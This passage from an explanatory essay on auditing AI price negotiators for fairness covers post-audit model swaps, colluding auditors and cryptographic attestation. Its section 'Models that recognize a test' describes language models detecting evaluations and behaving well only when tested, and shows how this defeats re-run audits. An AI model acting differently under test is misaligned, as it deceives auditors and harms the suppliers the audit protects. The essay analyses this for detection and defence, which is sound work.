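A company can also answer every question honestly and change the system later. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) examine this in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, using a framework that Yan and Zhang proposed. The company tells the auditor what type of model it uses before the audit, and the model then answers the auditor's questions honestly. Afterwards, the company may switch to any model of the same type that would have given the same answers, so repeating the questions would not reveal the switch. An audit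 is manipulation-proof if no such switch could change the measured unfairness by more than a small amount.

Godinot and colleagues prove that if the type of model is flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing questions beats picking them at random. But random questions don't offer much protection. Suppose a system approves or rejects 1,000 suppliers, 500 in each of two groups, and the auditor checks 50 from each group and finds equal approval rates. A replacement system must repeat those 100 answers, but it could approve all 450 unchecked suppliers in one group and reject all 450 in the other, so that the groups' approval rates differ by 90 percentage points. To guarantee a gap of no more than 10 points, the auditor would have to check 450 suppliers in each group.

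This is the worst case, and the paper deals with yes-or-no decisions rather than negotiation. But in its experiments with ordinary models, the more flexible ones were also harder to audit robustly, and the models behind AI negotiators are very flexible. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) finds that asking more questions and demanding more precise answers reduces the room for later changes but doesn't eliminate it. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than black-box access.

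The problem is much smaller for past deals. A signed contract doesn't change when the client updates its software, so a random sample of last month's contracts gives ordinary statistical evidence about all of that month's contracts. The auditor can't be certain that next month's contracts will be similar, and so has to keep sampling. A certificate that a negotiator is fair should expire when the client changes the model.

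The auditor may also be untrustworthy. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* considers several auditors who pool their results, one of whom secretly works for the company. Its defence is to have the auditors report repeatedly, so that the honest ones can compare each new report with past reports. This defence isn't available when a client hires a single auditor of its own choice.

### Models that recognize a test

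Fairwashing usually involves a company that decides to cheat. An AI negotiator could behave differently under test without anyone deciding to cheat, because language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reviews several studies that found this ability. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that each one internally represented tests differently from ordinary use.

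A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences. A re-run could therefore make a fair negotiator look exploitative or an exploitative one look fair.

Suppose the second of the two moderate tests relies on re-runs, and the negotiator recognizes 80% of them and behaves well in those. The test then catches 18% of exploitative deals instead of 90%. Of the 40 exploitative deals that failed the first test, only about 7 remain on the list, alongside 9 or 10 fair ones. The auditor misses 43 of the 50 exploitative deals, even though the short list still looks like the product of a careful process.

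An auditor can make re-runs harder to recognize by copying real suppliers' messages and using the system that handles real deals. Comparing prices in the re-runs with prices in real deals that started from similar facts would also help. If suppliers that know of no other buyer average 84 in the re-runs and 75 in real deals, the re-runs are not measuring how the negotiator behaves in real deals. The negotiator may have recognized the test, or the stand-in may have been unrealistic, but the auditor should distrust the results either way.

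### Proof of what the negotiator knew, and of what it did

Suitable cryptography or hardware could remedy some of these problems by letting a client provide an attestation, meaning evidence that others can check about what a program received or did. Xie distinguishes signal attestation, which proves what information the negotiator had, such as its estimate of what the goods were worth, from execution attestation, which proves that the price came from a rule the client had committed to in advance.

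C's deal could have both attestations. Suppose the client commits to splitting the difference between its own value and the supplier's reservation price. Signal attestation shows that the negotiator had the correct figures, 100 and 50. Execution attestation shows that it applied the rule and got 75. Both proofs are valid, but C still loses 5 because the rule doesn't include what C could get elsewhere.

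Even under a better rule, one that used the supplier's real outside option, the negotiator would calculate 75 again if nobody had entered C's other buyer in the file. Both attestations would again be valid, but they would prove only that the file contained no other buyer, not that none existed. The client could even arrange this by keeping A's conversation away from the program that sets C's price.

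Signal attestation can also help the stronger side get more. In Xie's model, when a seller's agent proves it received a favourable signal about the goods, the buyer has reason to value them more highly and may accept a higher price. If the proof doesn't lead to better trades, it only moves money from the buyer to the seller. Execution attestation is more useful against overcharging because it can show that the agent stayed within a limit, though not that the limit was fair.

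A complete proof also has several parts. Xie lists evidence of what the client authorized, which kinds of data the program used, and whether the committed program produced the offer. If each part covers 90% of what matters, the whole proof covers about 73%, according to a simple benchmark in the paper.

Attestation's advantage over an audit is that a party can check it before signing. An audit catches false claims only afterwards and only some of the time, and publishing a rule achieves little if there is no penalty for breaking it. A client may also gain from proving its own restraint. In one numerical example from Xie, a seller that can't prove it will hold back faces a buyer with strict demands. When the seller can prove this, the buyer relaxes those demands, and the seller's payoff rises by 29% before the cost of the proof. The example is theoretical, with values chosen to show that the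 effect is possible.

But a client that can choose what to prove will prefer facts that help its own position. It might readily prove that its negotiator followed the pricing rule, but never offer to prove which files it withheld from the negotiator. The auditor should therefore decide which facts the client must attest, make sure the attestation covers every component that helped set the price, and get the figure for C's other buyer from someone other than the client.
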